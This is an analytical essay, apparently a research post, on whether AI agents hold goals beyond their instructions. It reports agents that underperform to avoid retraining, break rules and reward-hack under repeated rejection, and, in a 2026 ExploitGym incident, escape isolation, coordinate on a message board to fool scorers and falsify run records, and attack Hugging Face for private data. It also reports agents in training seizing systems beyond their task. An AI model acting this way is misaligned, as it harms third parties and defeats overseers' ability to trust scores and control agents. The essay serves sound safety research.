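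*Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that when a model's work on a task led to a donation, how long it persisted depended on who would receive the money. This is closer to what pessimists predict, because the preference affected the model's effort and not just its answers. But it would support their case about future systems only if the same preference changed how hard a model works in many different kinds of task, including those where nobody has mentioned a donation.

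## Whether agents pursue goals beyond their instructions

Optimists and pessimists disagree most about whether a model's preferences, such as who should receive a donation, persist across tasks regardless of its instructions. If they do, today's models already have cross-context goals, and longer training may strengthen them.

### Following instructions or liking the work

The sceptic who debated Ruthenis thought that nearly all models seemed to have no goal beyond carrying out the current instruction, with Claude 3 Opus the main exception. A model that pursued task completion strategically would try to get more tasks, for example by persuading users to give it more work, and the sceptic saw no sign of this. The sceptic expected models to stay this way because following instructions is what makes them useful.

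Another participant had a different impression of the first widely used reasoning agents, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models seemed to like completing tasks in general, and they showed this in too many rollouts for it to be a quirk of one. The participant cited ablation experiments on o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. In an ablation, researchers change one feature of a scenario at a time to find out what the behaviour depends on. The participant said that neither obedience nor confusion could explain the results, and that the models had to have preferences about what happened after the episode, the single run that earns a score. According to the participant, some models would even give up reward within the episode.

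Suppose an agent does badly on a test after reading a memo that says high scorers will be retrained. Its instructions may have told it to protect some aim at all costs, so researchers delete that instruction. It may have misunderstood the memo, so they check that it can explain the memo correctly. They also write a version of the memo in which high scores have no consequences. If the agent still does badly without the instruction, but only when a high score would lead to retraining, neither the instruction nor a misunderstanding explains the poor score.

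Two other explanations are harder to rule out. The agent may read the memo as a hint about what its operators want, in which case it is still following instructions as it understands them. Or it may be continuing a familiar kind of story in which a machine discovers that people plan to change it. To test them, researchers would have to look for the same preference in situations that resemble neither the memo nor the story.

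A preference about what happens after a run is also different from a cross-context goal. A model might show a preference about its future only when a document mentions retraining. It could also pursue the same goal in every task without having any preference about what happens after the task ends.

The participant thought it would be surprising if training on longer tasks didn't make models care about more distant outcomes, since an agent that works for several weeks has to think about the later weeks. This is a good reason to expect models to care about the end of the job, but a weaker reason to expect them to care about anything after that.

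### A useless key

One way to look for unassigned goals is to place something tempting near the assigned one. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model had to move one step at a time through a square maze, 7 to 15 squares wide, to a marked goal. It could see the whole maze, so it didn't need to explore. Some mazes had far more walls than others. The model made 3,000 attempts, and the researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones.

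The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. But when the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, its performance showed no statistically significant change. The model therefore seems to have been steering toward the goal rather than repeating moves that suited a familiar layout. Limited ability explains its mistakes on harder mazes better than a weaker goal does.

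The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every attempt. When they removed the door and left the key, which now did nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves went toward the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed a useless key, which the model collected in 67.3% of attempts. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 attempts of each kind, this gap could easily be due to chance.

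The model's attraction to keys went beyond its instructions, but it looks more like a heuristic tied to particular contexts than a goal. Keys usually open something in games and stories, and the instructions explained what keys and doors do, which may have suggested that this key mattered. The attraction was also weak, since about 97% of the model's moves were optimal in the maze without a door. We would have more reason to call it a goal if the same model also went out of its way to collect useless keys in a text adventure and a simulated warehouse.

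### Long sessions and repeated failure

Long sessions can change how a model behaves even if nobody offers it another goal. Jhaveri and colleagues cite several studies in which models drifted away from their personas, the characters they present to users, during long conversations or agentic work. They also cite evidence that a model complies more readily with harmful requests the further it has drifted from its usual persona.

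Persona drift could make a model safer in one way and less safe in another. A model that can't maintain its public character for a whole session may be equally bad at maintaining a secret goal. But developers also want a model to be helpful and honest in every task. If that character fades during long sessions, the model may become less safe just when people are relying on it to work alone.

Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B. The model's responses expressed more frustration, and it broke rules more often. For example, its rate of looking at an answer key rose by 38 percentage points. Training the model on its own narrated solutions reduced both the frustration and the rule-breaking, even with the same history of rejections. The researchers call these results preliminary.

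Jhaveri and colleagues argue that a model's goals can't fully explain its conduct. In one study they cite, researchers strengthened an internal pattern associated with desperation. Blackmail rose from 22% to 72% of cases and reward hacking from 5% to 70%, although in their view the model's goals and its understanding of the situation stayed the same. This is hard to verify, because the intervention may also have changed what the model was trying to achieve. A persistent agent can also learn from rejection that honest attempts aren't working, which gives it a reason to try something else, whether or not it has anything like a feeling about its failure.

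### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and return a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. Under the instructions, no other method would count. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data.

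Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and describes as highly persistent. Most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs. They couldn't read all of this themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report.

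After working for hours, the agent that started the main board concluded that its task was impossible and asked whether any other agent had an idea. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for a perfect score. However, they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that a second check would fail anyone who hadn't used the specified weakness. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most activity on the board was about how to fool a check that OpenAI wasn't using.

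The attack grew out of this effort. Agents hoped to find records of other runs at Hugging Face that would reveal how the scoring worked. METR judged this a more important motive than finding legitimate solutions, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had none. OpenAI's technical report instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. On either account, they attacked Hugging Face to help themselves pass a test. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs it had to break into. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, but its run ended soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

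### What each side can claim from the incident

Optimists can point out that agents on the board mostly discussed tasks that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's own tests. These 198 tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym's 898 tasks but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them work for longer. If the models had a general desire for power or freedom, we might expect many agents with solvable tasks to join as well. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an agent that solves its task stops working and has less time to find the board.

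OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its models rarely gave up on ExploitGym tasks, whereas Kimi K2.6 gave up on its simulated shop.

However, persistence on the assigned task can't fully explain the agents' behavior, because the task was to use a particular weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". An agent that was only following its instructions would have reported that the task was impossible. These agents instead tried to get a passing score by working around the rule about methods.

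METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part. At least one agent refused because it considered the activity malicious.

The incident therefore counts against the sceptic's claim that models simply try to do what each instruction says. It gives some support to Soares's prediction that systems will pursue something other than what people asked for. But the agents' target, a passing score, is very close to what training rewards and much less strange than the tangle of unintended goals that Soares expects. The incident is also closer to one observation than to 700, because nearly all the agents ran on the same weights and read the same messages.

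Pessimists can also cite the agents' efforts to deceive. METR found that agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of a run in at least 20% of the runs it examined, and that in about 7% they successfully tested a way to do so on a small scale. In the cases it saw, the agents always said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, never people. They described these plans openly in their chains of thought and didn't seem interested in disguising that reasoning. An agent with a secret long-term goal would have had good reason to hide it from its developers. But the agents may have left their reasoning open only because they assumed that nobody would check it.

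After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the software and instructions it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. This fits the optimists' view that behaviour depends on context. The instructions for Codex, OpenAI's programming product, encourage models to stay within bounds, so the models may have obeyed a clear rule about conduct even though they had earlier tried to evade a rule about scoring. A pessimist could reply that the product setting may also have made the models expect closer supervision.

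A hundredfold reduction may not be enough when there are many agents. If 5% of 20,000 agents would attack something outside their task, reducing that rate a hundredfold would still leave ten that would. In July, one agent's request for help started the board that hundreds of others joined.

### Projects that outlived a single run

The message board also blurred the distinction between a rollout and the weights, because the agents had created a shared memory. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it detailed notes so it could take over the research. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of those agents passed parts of their work on to others.

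Most of these agents had different programs to break into, but they worked together on a general way to fool the scorer. Nobody had assigned them this project. It was stored in text that new agents could read, so it could continue after any one run ended and didn't have to be in the weights. The sceptic had discussed only whether developers would join an AI's separate contexts, but here the agents joined them without any developer intending it.

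Some agents also took part in experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. According to METR, "recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In one message, a recruiter argued that the volunteer had nothing to lose because it had already seen its flag by illegitimate means and would fail the supposed second check anyway.

These experiments are hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. If it volunteers, it gives up 0.02 expected passes and the group gains three expected passes. An agent that volunteers for the sake of those three passes has a goal beyond its own run.

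The volunteers may simply have mistaken requests on the board for instructions, as METR notes. OpenAI also trains its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks the habit of cooperating spread to unofficial channels. If so, the volunteers were still following instructions, as the sceptic would expect, but not the ones their operators had given them. That would hardly make them safer, since anyone able to post a message could redirect them.

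### High scores as a general goal

Christiano predicted in 2023 that broadly successful models would come to want reward, or something closely tied to it. The incident alone can't confirm this, because all the agents were taking the same test. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, so the evidence about other tasks comes from OpenAI.

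When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found similar behaviour in very different tasks. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, broke into the place that held the library and copied it. Another had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one, so the agent took control of the system it was running on and changed the time directly. The training program rewarded the first agent, and it also rewarded models in cases like the second.

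OpenAI also found that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. Attempts to probe systems outside the task increased in at least one of those runs. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent, but more serious forms of it, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply. OpenAI measured these trends by searching the models' written reasoning afterwards, so the results depend on how well its searches detected such behaviour.

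The pattern fits Christiano's prediction, but the examples don't all point to the same goal. The agent that copied the library seems to have put a passing result ahead of the real task. The agent that changed the time did exactly what its instructions asked, though by drastic means. A context-bound heuristic such as "if the expected tool fails, look for another way in" could explain both cases, and training on thousands of faulty or very difficult tasks could easily produce it.

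It is also unclear whether the agents in July wanted reward itself. ExploitGym was an evaluation, which developers use to measure a model, not to change its weights, so passing would not have reinforced anything. The agents tried to pass anyway, which fits a desire for something that accompanied reward in training, such as a passing mark, better than a desire for reward. But they may not have known whether they were in training.

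If models have a general habit of seeking high scores, it would count as a cross-context goal, because they would bring it to many tasks whatever their instructions said. It would also lead them to neglect assigned work for the same unassigned outcome, a high score, since an agent that cheats leaves the real task undone.

Such a goal could still be very short-sighted. A student who wants a top mark in every course may forget each course after the exam. Another student, who wants the best possible degree, may have a plan that connects all the courses, neglecting an easy one to make time for a hard one and trying to influence how the university sets its exams. The sceptic observes that models don't try to obtain more tasks. This is evidence against a goal like the second student's, but not much evidence against one like the first student's, which would give a model no reason to seek more tasks.

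A model like the first student would have little reason to cooperate for years while waiting for a chance to seize power. But it could still do serious harm during a task, as the July incident shows. The difference between the two kinds of goal also matters less as tasks get longer, because an agent that wants a high score at the end of a six-month project has six months to gather resources and stop people from interfering.

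Score-seeking might also lead to worse behaviour. Jhaveri and colleagues describe a study in which models that had learned to exploit their scoring went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious people. When the researchers told the models that exploiting the scoring was acceptable, they still learned to do it but didn't develop the other bad behaviour. The proposed explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with being a bad agent, and that permission breaks the association. If so, how much other bad behaviour follows from cheating depends partly on what the model associates with it.

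Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by giving agents impossible tasks in programming, research and customer service. All the agents would be told to report any task they found impossible, but only some would receive full marks for an honest report. An agent that followed instructions would report the problem in either case, while one that sought high scores would do so reliably only when reporting it earned full marks. To test for a goal that extended beyond the current run, researchers could offer agents a benefit in later runs in exchange for a low score now. They would then need to check whether agents accepted the offer in all three kinds of work, without any instruction or message from another agent telling them to.
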